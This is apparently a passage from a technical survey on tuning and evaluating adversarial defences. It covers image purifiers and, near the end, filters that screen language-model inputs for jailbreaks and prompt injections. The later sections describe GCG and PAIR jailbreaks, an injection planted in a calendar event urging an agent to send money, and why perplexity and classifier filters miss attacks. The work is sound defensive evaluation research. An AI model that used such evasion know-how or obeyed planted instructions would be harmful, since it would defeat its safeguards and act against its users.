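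On ImageNet the trade-off is smaller but goes in the same direction. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy against the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, lowered it against the query attack from 34% to 23%, and reduced clean accuracy by 13 points.

Zimmer and Karame explain the conflict by how smooth the model is, meaning how gradually its loss changes as the image changes. Let δ be the smallest change that fools the model, c the rise in loss needed to fool it, g the gradient of the loss at the original image, and σ the largest curvature of the loss there. Then

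‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

A larger σ lowers this guaranteed minimum, so a less smooth model may have weak points closer to the original image that a query attack can find. But a less smooth model tends to resist transfer attacks better, because the attacker's own models are usually smooth, and a direction that raises their loss often fails to raise the loss of a less smooth one. A low learning rate makes the model less smooth, which helps against transfer attacks but hurts against query attacks.

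The published scores are enough to run the protocol, with the two attacks as two families and the 15 learning rates as the candidates. The rule below picks the learning rate with the highest robust accuracy and breaks ties by clean accuracy. Only the attacks are held out, because the published table has no separate scores for tuning images.

| Model | Tuned on transfer: transfer score (%) | Same setting: query score (%) | Tuned on query: query score (%) | Same setting: transfer score (%) | Highest worst score of any learning rate (%) |
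|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 49 | 15 | 29 | 0 | 21 |
| Seven models, all the data each | 52 | 35 | 41 | 0 | 38 |
| Three models, a third of the data each | 66 | 32 | 48 | 7 | 35 |
| Five models, a fifth each | 69 | 30 | 47 | 48 | 47 |
| Seven models, a seventh each | 70 | 38 | 48 | 17 | 46 |

Some attacks are harder than others, so the effect of not tuning on an attack should be measured by comparing scores for that same attack. Holding out the query attack lowers its score by between 6 points (from 41% to 35%) and 17 points (from 47% to 30%). Holding out the transfer attack lowers its score by between 21 and 59 points.

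In the five-model row, the learning rate tuned on the query attack also does well against the transfer attack, but this was partly luck. Learning rates of 0.08, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 scored 47%, 45%, 45% and 44% against the query attack, and a new sample of 1,000 images could easily reverse these differences. Against the transfer attack, the same learning rates scored 48%, 45%, 14% and 6%. When several settings nearly tie in tuning, reporting all their scores against the held-out attack is worthwhile.

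Retraining adds more uncertainty. The default configuration appears in all four parameter sweeps, where the single model scored 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% against the query attack. Sampling 1,000 images doesn't explain an 8-point spread, so the training runs or some other difference between the sweeps must contribute. The 14-point loss in the first row is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain, as is the 8-point gap between tuning per attack and using one learning rate. The losses against the transfer attack are far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

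The 49% in the first row also depends on the source models. The transfer attack used ten models with different architectures, all trained with default parameters. In a separate measurement, a default model's gradients were somewhat aligned with the target's when the target had a high learning rate (median cosine similarity of about 0.25) and almost unrelated when it had a low one. So the low learning rate may help partly because it makes the target unlike the attacker's models. An attacker who trained models at a low learning rate might do better, and testing with held-out source models would measure by how much.

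### The same attack on new images

Using different images for tuning and testing makes much less difference if the attack stays the same. Rice and colleagues used PGD on both the validation images and the test images, so the 0.2-point gap they found between the two ways of choosing a checkpoint isolates the effect of reusing images. A thousand validation images were enough because they give a standard error of about 1.6 points for an error rate near 47%, much smaller than the 8.2-point difference between stopping at the right time and training to the end in their main CIFAR-10 experiment.

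The 0.2-point figure comes from one model on one dataset. Choosing a checkpoint matters on other datasets too, because robust error also rose late in training on CIFAR-100 (from 71.9% to 78.6%) and ImageNet (from 62.7% to 85.5%).

The larger problem was unequal tuning. TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement over ordinary PGD training. That figure came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. They then chose the checkpoint for ordinary PGD training the same way, using the same architecture and attack, and its error was 42.3%, which showed that most of the apparent improvement had come from stopping early.

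A comparison of filters can also mislead if a paper sweeps the settings of its new filter and runs the older ones at their defaults, because the sweep may account for the difference in scores. Every filter should be tuned on the same attacks, with a similar number of candidate settings.

### Ranking settings with a cheap attack

Strong attacks are slow, so a developer may want to rank the settings with a fast attack and use the slow one only at the end. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested a related shortcut for adversarial training. They evaluated 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 GPU hours, and compared each configuration's error when training used 20-step PGD with its error when training used an attack that needs less compute.

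On ImageNet, the correlation was above 95% for every faster attack, including FGSM. On the other two datasets, the correlation for PGD with 5 or 10 steps stayed above 80% and was usually above 90%, but for FGSM it fell as low as 53%, with the lowest values mostly at larger attack strengths. Mendes and colleagues attribute the low FGSM correlations to a known weakness of FGSM training, in which a model's robustness can suddenly collapse. The median reduction in training time on ImageNet was 54% with FGSM and 42% with five-step PGD.

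A high correlation over thousands of configurations doesn't guarantee that the faster attack finds the best one. Many of the configurations may be bad, and any attack can separate those from the good ones. The faster attacks here were also similar to the slower one. Mendes and colleagues' search program used the faster attacks to choose which configurations to run in full, not to produce final results. It reached equally good configurations up to 2.1 times as fast as the same program without the faster attacks.

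An attack can give a nearly perfect ranking of settings and still give a badly wrong score. In the JPEG sweep on the vision transformer, the eight quality settings came out in almost the same order under the static attack, which takes little compute, as under the adaptive attack, which takes much more. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Yet the top score was 92.5% under the static attack and 4.8% under the adaptive one.

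A fast attack can be useful for making a shortlist, as long as the reported scores come from the slow attack. With the L∞ version of CW on CIFAR-10, testing three settings would take just under 19 hours, compared with 50 hours for all eight. It makes sense to include one setting that the fast attack ranked low, because if that setting does well against the slow attack, the shortlist isn't reliable.

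### When the attack is known

Holding out attacks makes sense when the developer doesn't know which attack to expect, but sometimes the developer does know. Suppose a company runs a classifier on a device that attackers can't query, and its records show that all the attackers use the same published transfer attack. With the single CIFAR-10 model, a learning rate of 0.0002 would give 49% robust accuracy against that attack, while 0.0008, the rate with the highest worst-case score, would give 39%. Choosing 0.0008 would lower the company's robust accuracy by 10 points and protect only against an attack that can't be carried out on this device.

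The same reasoning applies to a mixture of attacks. If a share q of the attacks are query attacks, average robust accuracy is 49 − 34q at a learning rate of 0.0002, 39 − 18q at 0.0008, and 29q at 0.08. The compromise setting, 0.0008, has the highest average only when q is between about 63% and 83%. A developer who knows the mix would do better with 0.0002 below that range and 0.08 above it.

But this works only if the mix of attacks doesn't change in response to the defence. If attackers can switch, they will use whichever attack works better, and the compromise is then the best of the three.

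A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence about real attackers, such as logs or a captured tool. Many papers test against PGD, but this shows only that researchers use it. The developer should still measure the final score on new images. Testing the chosen setting against the other attack families as well takes little extra work, and it tells whoever deploys the model how much protection against those attacks they give up by specialising.

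### What a developer can claim

| How the developer got the score | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Tuned and tested on attack A, with the same images | The filter can reach roughly this score against A, though the figure is probably a little high |
| Tuned on A, tested on A with new images | A fair estimate against A, at the tested strength |
| Tuned on other families, tested on A with new images | A fair estimate against A when the developer did not prepare for it |
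| Rotated through every family | How well the selection rule copes with a new family, if that family resembles the ones tested |

None of these supports a claim that a filter is "robust to unseen attacks". The developer chose the test families from attacks that researchers had already published, so they aren't a random sample of future attacks. Four good folds are encouraging, but a fifth family could still bring robust accuracy close to zero, as the transfer attack did for models tuned on the query attack. A more accurate claim would be "the rule chose settings that scored at least 40% against each of four families it had not used". If all the attacks were static, the developer also has to say that the attacker did not take the filter into account.

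## Attacking the defence again after the setting is fixed

If all the held-out attacks are static, none of them is adapted to the filter's setting, so rotating through them shows little about what an attacker who knows the setting could do.

Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it, are an extreme example. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. In one test, they ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 classifier alone, with L∞ changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, and then passed the altered images through the purifier. Accuracy was 0% without the purifier and 89.58% with it, about the same as on clean images (89.02%). Accuracy with the purifier was 90.37% under the L2 version of the attack, against 91.03% on clean images. A developer who tuned on one of these attacks and held out the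 other would have concluded that neither did any damage. When Nie and colleagues recomputed the L∞ attack with the purifier included, accuracy fell to 70.64%, and the strongest later attacks reduce it to between 41% and 47%.

### The order of work

1. Fix every setting and write it down. This includes choices that don't look like settings, such as how many random purifications the filter averages over.
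2. Give the attacker the code, the values and a set of images that had no part in the choice.
3. Design the attack for this filter at this setting, and try more than one way of computing its gradient.
4. Strengthen the attack until the score stops falling.
5. Save the altered images, pass them through the filter afresh and report that robust accuracy, together with the details of the attack.

A developer can also use adaptive attacks earlier to compare candidate settings, which is better than comparing them on static attacks. But the reported score still has to come from an attack designed after the setting is fixed.

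Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) give an example of step 4 in *ADBM*. DiffPure had 45.83% robust accuracy under their attack with 200 iterations and 20 random draws per iteration. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%. Both differences are well within the error.

A plateau like this is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Nie and colleagues also added random draws until the score levelled off, which took five draws for the L∞ attack. They used 20 draws to be safe and still overstated robustness by more than 20 points, because the attack's weakness was in how it computed the gradient.

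### Getting a gradient through the filter

An attacker using PGD needs the gradient of the loss ℓ(h(g(x)), y) with respect to the image x. By the chain rule, this is

Jᵀ ∇_z ℓ(h(z), y), with z = g(x),

where J contains the derivatives of the filter's output with respect to its input. For a filter that rounds, J is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction to move in. The usual answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the real filter forwards, but replace J with the derivatives of a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest replacement treats the filter as if it returned x unchanged, which is reasonable when the filter changes the image only a little.

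A random filter creates a different problem, since a change that defeats one draw may fail against the next. The attacker therefore averages the loss over n draws r₁, …, rₙ of the filter's randomness and follows the gradient of

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(g(x; rᵢ)), y).

Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the draws can leave the attack without a useful direction, so an evaluation that uses EOT may still overstate the filter's robustness. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to defeat.

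Diffusion purifiers are random and differentiable, but DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and storing everything needed to differentiate through them takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. A surrogate attack replaces the 100 steps with fewer, longer ones and differentiates through those. Gradient checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

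In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured how much the attack's gradient matters. They attacked three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, once with BPDA and once with exact gradients from checkpointing. The energy-based purifier moves an image towards more probable ones in 1,500 small, noisy steps.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy, BPDA (%) | Robust accuracy, exact gradient (%) |
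|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| A diffusion purifier with discrete steps | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| An energy-based purifier | 49.8 | 6.1 |

The attacks in both columns are adaptive in the ordinary sense, since the attacker knew about the purifier each time. A claim that a filter "withstands adaptive attacks" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the attacker computed the gradient.

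Some newer purifiers run their own optimisation on each image, which creates another way to get the attack wrong. *TARO* (2026) explains that an attacker must differentiate through the whole optimisation, including its second derivatives. An attack that treats the inner gradient as a constant leaves out part of the true gradient. A developer can also choose a filter that is easier to test. *NADD* (2026) describes a purifier with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients during evaluation.

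### Choosing DiffPure's noise level

DiffPure's main setting is t*, the time at which it stops adding noise and starts removing it. The noisy image is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε,

where ε is random noise with variance 1 and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90. If pixels run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 of 255 brightness steps, which is five times the largest change the attacker can make to any pixel.

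Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, which favours a large t*. They also prove a bound on how far the purified image can end up from the clean one. With high probability, the distance is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. This favours a small t*. In fact, the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the filter does nothing, so the theory explains why there is a trade-off but can't say where the best setting lies.

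Their experiments used these values:

| Test | Attack | t* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, "unseen threats" | L∞, L2 and an attack that shifts pixels | 0.125 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 0.15 |
| CelebA-HQ, photos of faces | L∞, 16/255 | 0.4 and 0.5 |

The first two rows show per-attack tuning, since t* changes with the attack while the dataset and classifiers stay the same. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the best t* varies with the attack. (Their discussion gives 0.075 for L∞ and 0.1 for L2, the reverse of their results tables. The tables are probably right, because the same passage says that the L2 attack disturbs images least and that weaker disturbances need less noise.) They measured robust accuracy on 512 test images and do not mention using separate images to choose t*. The third row is a more careful test because it uses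 one setting against three attacks. Robust accuracy was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

Under BPDA, choosing t* separately for each attack raised the L∞ score by about four points compared with using the L2 setting for both. The score was 81.40% at t* = 0.1, the L∞ setting, and 77.43% at 0.075, the L2 setting. This difference is small compared with the error from the gradient.

### What a stronger attack did to the settings

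In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure with PGD and 20 random draws. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method, 46.84% with a surrogate of 20 denoising steps, and 62.93% with a coarser surrogate of four steps. The 16-point difference between the two surrogates came from the quality of the approximation alone. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60% even with the 20-step surrogate.

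The stronger attack also changed which settings looked good. The clearest case is guidance, an option in a rival purifier called GDMP that keeps the purified image close to the input. One version measures closeness by squared error, the other by structural similarity.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, BPDA (%) | Robust accuracy, surrogate gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
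| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Under BPDA, the three options are within two points of each other in robust accuracy, and guidance appears to raise clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Under the stronger attack, structural similarity guidance lowers robust accuracy by more than 31 points, so a developer who maximised clean accuracy would pick the least robust of the three options. The drop makes sense because a purifier that stays close to its input also preserves more of the attacker's changes.

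Nie and colleagues had also found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite for one such classifier. Its robust accuracy was 69.03% without purification, but fell to 58.24% with 100 forward steps (t* = 0.1) and 52.97% with 200. None of the noise levels they tested gave higher robust accuracy than using no purifier.

For an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy rose as the number of forward steps increased to 200 and then fell, so the best t* was about twice the value Nie and colleagues had used. As with JPEG, a stronger attack seems to require a stronger filter. However, Lee and Kim also used only five denoising steps in this experiment, so the attack was not the only difference.

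They argue that since diffusion models train without adversarial examples, "proper validation of hyperparameters is impossible in general". This is correct if validation has to cover all future attackers, but too strong as a claim about validation in general, because a developer can attack a separate set of images and choose the setting on those. Doing so gives a fair estimate for that attack, which is the most any tuning method can guarantee.

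Lee and Kim searched extensively for the settings that gave their own purifier the highest robust accuracy. They settled on eight rounds of purification, with more noise in the later rounds and a different schedule for each of three datasets. They then tried six surrogate attacks on the finished purifier and reported the lowest score, which on CIFAR-10 was 55.82% against DiffPure's 46.84%. But the attack that gave that score used seven denoising steps to approximate 470, whereas the one on DiffPure used 20 to approximate 100. Since a coarser surrogate had made DiffPure look 16 points better, part of the nine-point gain may come from a weaker attack. Lee and Kim had also tuned their own purifier but left DiffPure at its original setting.

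### Forward steps under an exact gradient

Li and colleagues used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with exact gradients. They then varied the number of forward steps, which sets t*, while keeping the number of denoising steps at five and using a sampler that adds no noise during denoising.

| Forward steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4 | 42.2 |
| 110 | 91.2 | 43.8 |
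| 120 | 91.0 | 44.5 |
| 130 | 89.8 | 47.9 |
| 140 | 89.5 | 48.4 |
| 150 | 87.9 | 49.0 |

Across this range, robust accuracy keeps rising and clean accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps increases. Going from 100 steps to 150 adds 6.9 points under attack but loses 4.5 points on clean images, so it improves overall accuracy only if at least about 40% of inputs are attacked. Few deployments come close to that, so 100 steps is probably better for most of them, even though its robust accuracy is lower.

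With this sampler, robust accuracy stayed between 41.0% and 42.2% whether the purifier took one denoising step or 100. A long chain of steps increases the computation an attack needs without making the filter stronger. A developer who tunes against an attack with limited computation can easily mistake that increase for a stronger filter.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes. This raised robust accuracy, averaged over L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, to 53.5%, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure at the same number of steps. The adversarially trained model that did best against L∞ attacks scored 70.7% on them, but only 8.5% against L1 and 29.0% against L2, neither of which was used in its training. Purification therefore still has an advantage when the kind of attack is unknown, even after the corrections.

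### Recent evaluations

DiffPure's setting has stayed the same while attacks have improved, so its published scores show how much an evaluation can overstate the robustness of a filter with fixed settings. The table covers L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), another evaluation with exact gradients.

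| Evaluation | How the attacker computed the gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Through the classifier only (static) | 89.6 |
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | 81.4 |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.6 |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact | 56.0 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate with 20 steps | 46.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.8 |
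| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.8 |

Each of the last three scores comes from about 500 images and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so they are consistent with each other. The 56.0% is harder to explain, and suggests that exact gradients alone don't make an evaluation reliable and that the rest of the attack also needs checking. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from a reported 40.9% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.4% to 34% with another, though they tested only 100 images.

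Randomness can make a defence look either more or less robust than it is. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues got robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% when they purified each attacked image once. When they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications, the scores ranged only from 55% to 58%. They also got 61.6% on the altered images from *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack with a reported robust accuracy of 46.9%. An attack program makes the filter look worse than it is on average if it stops at the first unlucky purification and counts it as a success.

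Whether one unlucky purification should count depends on the deployment. Suppose the filter handles an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes DiffPure's reputation to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each image once. It concludes that diffusion purification "collapses" once an evaluation allows for randomness and resubmission. Averaging over 50 purifications would remove most of this risk, but Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for a single one on a V100 graphics card, so 50 would take almost nine minutes per image. A developer should test the defence with the number of purifications the deployed system will use, and allow as many attempts as a real attacker would get.

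The amount of computation needed for testing is a serious obstacle. For one image, the attack by Li and colleagues runs the denoising network 100 × 200 × 20 = 400,000 times. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 cards for two days to attack a weaker purifier with nine steps, starting from just 64 correctly classified images. They estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images.

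### Feature squeezing after publication

The filters from *Feature Squeezing* take almost no computing time, so an adaptive attack on them is much easier to run. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed one against Xu and colleagues' joint detector. It produced images with small changes that both fooled the model and passed the detector.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by strengthening existing attacks, without adapting them to the filters. The detector had done well at the attack strengths used in its evaluation but failed at higher ones, which testing at a held-out strength could have revealed.

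Xu and colleagues objected that the adaptive attack by He and colleagues had no limit on how much it could change an image. The objection is partly valid, because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. But an attack that runs without a limit may still end with a small change, and then it counts as a success under any limit above that size. Reporting robust accuracy at several limits would settle the question. The developer should choose those limits before seeing the results, since a limit chosen afterwards can be set just below the size of the changes that the attack needed.

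### Retuning after each attack

A developer who hoped their filter would score 70% and got 42% will want to change something. If they raise t*, run the same attack again and report the better score, they have used the attack as tuning data, even though the attack is adaptive.

Luck accounts for a small part of the resulting error. If five settings each had a true robust accuracy of 46% and were tested on 512 images with independent errors, the top score would be about 2.6 points too high. The larger danger is that the search finds settings at which the attack program works badly. A longer chain or more randomness can raise the score by making the gradient less useful to the attack, as happened with fifty rounds of JPEG, and a developer who keeps the highest score will tend to keep those settings. Testing on new images doesn't help, because the same program will fail on them in the same way.

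The developer can limit the damage by deciding in advance how many rounds of attack and repair to allow, say three, and recording every setting and score. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that using five denoising steps instead of 100 would reduce the computation in each round, since the same attack then needs 20,000 runs of the network per image. After the last round, the developer freezes the filter and gives it to someone who took no part in the tuning. That person tests it on images that weren't used in the tuning and is free to design a new attack, and the developer publishes the result whatever it is.

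If the developer changes the filter after that, the published score applies only to the old version, and the new one needs another final test. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would provide 19 separate sets of 512, but a fresh attacker is harder to find. The attacker can be someone who worked on the defence. Mitch Hill, for example, helped to introduce the energy-based purifier and later co-authored the 2026 attack that reduced it to 6.1%. The final attacker needs a method that the developer hasn't already tuned against, and enough time to make it work.

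## Setting thresholds for filters on language-model inputs

Developers also put filters in front of language models, mostly to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an AI agent that looks up a calendar event for its user may find an instruction to send money to a stranger in the event's description.

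*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) limits attack strength by capping the attacker's computation rather than the size of the change to the input. People don't check the inputs to language models, so an attacker gains little by keeping a change small. The clean data for a text filter should be benign text, meaning ordinary inputs that contain neither an attack nor a harmful request, because the operator also wants to block harmful requests that nobody has altered.

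### A perplexity cut-off

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words),

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a cut-off. It suits attacks such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appends a string of optimised gibberish to a harmful request.

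Jain and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before the GCG attack had added anything to them. At that setting, at most 1% of the GCG prompts got past the filter on each of five models. They chose the cut-off without using attacked data, but the clean data they used was unusual. The filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from another collection, AlpacaEval, with rates from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model.

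Sampling error can't explain this. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a new prompt from the same source would have a 1 in 521 (about 0.2%) chance of exceeding them all. The actual rate was roughly 30 times higher, probably because ordinary instructions are more varied than AdvBench's short requests.

A second version of the filter checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window exceeds the cut-off. Jain and colleagues compared several window lengths on attacked prompts and found that ten worked best on average, so this setting depends partly on attacked data. This version flagged 8.9% of the AlpacaEval instructions.

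Other researchers have reused the rule of taking the maximum. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, used the lowest cut-off that blocked none of its original samples. A filter set this way always has a false-positive rate of zero on the text used to set it, so that rate doesn't show how often the filter would block other harmless text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) chose a cut-off that 99.9% of its validation text passed. This cut-off is more stable because no single unusual prompt determines it, but an attack that took the filter into account still got through.

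Later work has mostly found that perplexity isn't enough by itself, for reasons a developer would miss by tuning the cut-off on GCG alone. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples, and perplexity varied so much between inputs that any cut-off would produce many errors. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

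### Random changes to the prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took a different approach, based on the observation that GCG's gibberish stops working if a few of its characters change. Their filter works in three steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and use a judge program to decide which answers are jailbroken.
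3. If more than half are jailbroken, return one of those answers. Otherwise, return one of the others.

If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the rest, the filter succeeds with probability

Σ_{t ≥ N/2} (N choose t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t).

With α = 0.8, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time and ten copies stop it 99.4% of the time.

Robey and colleagues tried five values of q, from 2 to 20, and six values of N, from 5 to 10. Their main chart shows the best-performing of these 30 combinations. They disclose this in an appendix and suggest that users might run the same sweep, but users can't run it against attacks that haven't happened yet.

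The sweep may have made a large difference for GPT-3.5 against PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until it works. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. In a separate comparison with q fixed at 5 and N at 10, success fell from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six. The two experiments may have used different attack prompts, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. On Vicuna and GPT-4, PAIR's success fell by roughly half in both experiments.

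The judge also influences which q looks best. At high values of q, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judge for GCG counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so these harmless replies could raise the measured attack success rate. A developer who picked q from those scores would be fitting it partly to the judge.

A limit on the loss of clean accuracy would have ruled out most of the settings. Without the filter, Llama 2 scored 76.7% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%. With ten copies and scattered changes, it scored 66.5% at q = 2 and 62.1% at q = 5. The smallest published loss for Llama 2 was 4.1 points, which required 20 copies.

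### Choosing a threshold at a fixed false-positive rate

Most newer text filters are classifiers that give each input a score between 0 and 1 and flag those that score above a threshold. The default threshold is usually 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. A developer can instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to the value that gives that rate on benign text.

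Suppose the target false-positive rate is 1% and the developer has 10,000 benign inputs. The developer scores them all and puts the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000), or 0.1 percentage points, so the false-positive rate on new text of the same kind should be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 500 inputs, the standard error would be 0.44 points, and the true rate could easily be near 2%.

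Now suppose the 10,000 calibration inputs were questions to a chatbot, but a fifth of the deployed inputs are records returned by software tools, and 10% of those records exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, or 280 false alarms per 10,000 benign inputs. Calibrating on a million chatbot questions would give the same result. If 20 attacks arrive alongside 10,000 benign inputs and the detector catches 16, about one alarm in 18 is real.

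The calibration text should therefore resemble the deployed text as closely as possible, and it should not also serve as test text. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) removes any overlap between the calibration and test sets. Difficult benign text is also useful for testing. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes benign prompts with attack-like wording, which expose detectors that rely on trigger words. But such prompts are rare in most deployments, so a developer who calibrated only on them would set the threshold too high and miss attacks.

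### One threshold on several kinds of text

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a detector's errors vary from one source of text to another. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs, some benign and some containing jailbreaks, injections or harmful requests. Each detector was a linear probe, which computes a score from a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained each probe on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each dataset in turn.

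With a threshold of 0.5 and Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the false-positive rates on the five wholly benign datasets were as follows.

| Benign dataset left out of training | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4 |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0 |
| SoftAge (prompts) | 4.9 |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6 |
| Enron (business emails) | 17.4 |

A team that checked the probe on Dolly and then deployed it on email would get over 40 times as many false alarms as it expected. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

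Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them, hides the problem. It gave an AUROC of 99.6%, but the figure was 91.2% when Fomin left out whole datasets. Across four language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can score well by recognising a dataset's style without learning what an attack looks like. A simple classifier could identify which dataset an input came from 96.6% of the time.

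Even the scores on left-out datasets may be slightly too high, because Fomin used them to choose which layer to read for most of the models. On Llama, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and position.

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while accuracy on jailbreaks and injections fell by one percentage point or less. Fomin attributes the drop to the two datasets of harmful requests producing similar activations in the language model, which had made leaving out only one of them an easier test. The datasets still differ considerably, since the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when Fomin left out each one alone.

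Comparing detectors at different false-positive rates can reverse their ranking. The next table compares the probe with two of Meta's released detectors. An indirect injection is an injection planted in outside data, such as an email.

| Detector | False-positive rate (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) | Indirect injections caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
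| Probe, matched to Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Probe, matched to Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 20.4 | 20.5 |

At its default threshold, the probe catches far more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2, but it catches about half as many when both have the same false-positive rate. Fomin states in the list of contributions that the probe catches more at matched rates, but these figures show the opposite.

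### Fifteen detectors in front of agents

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses three benchmarks to test fifteen released detectors on the text they would have to screen inside an agent. AgentDojo simulates an office worker's tools, such as email, banking and travel booking. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

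Both agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, so these outputs were certain to be benign. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output "injected" if it differed from the clean run. Searching for the attack's exact wording had failed earlier because AgentDojo breaks long text across lines.

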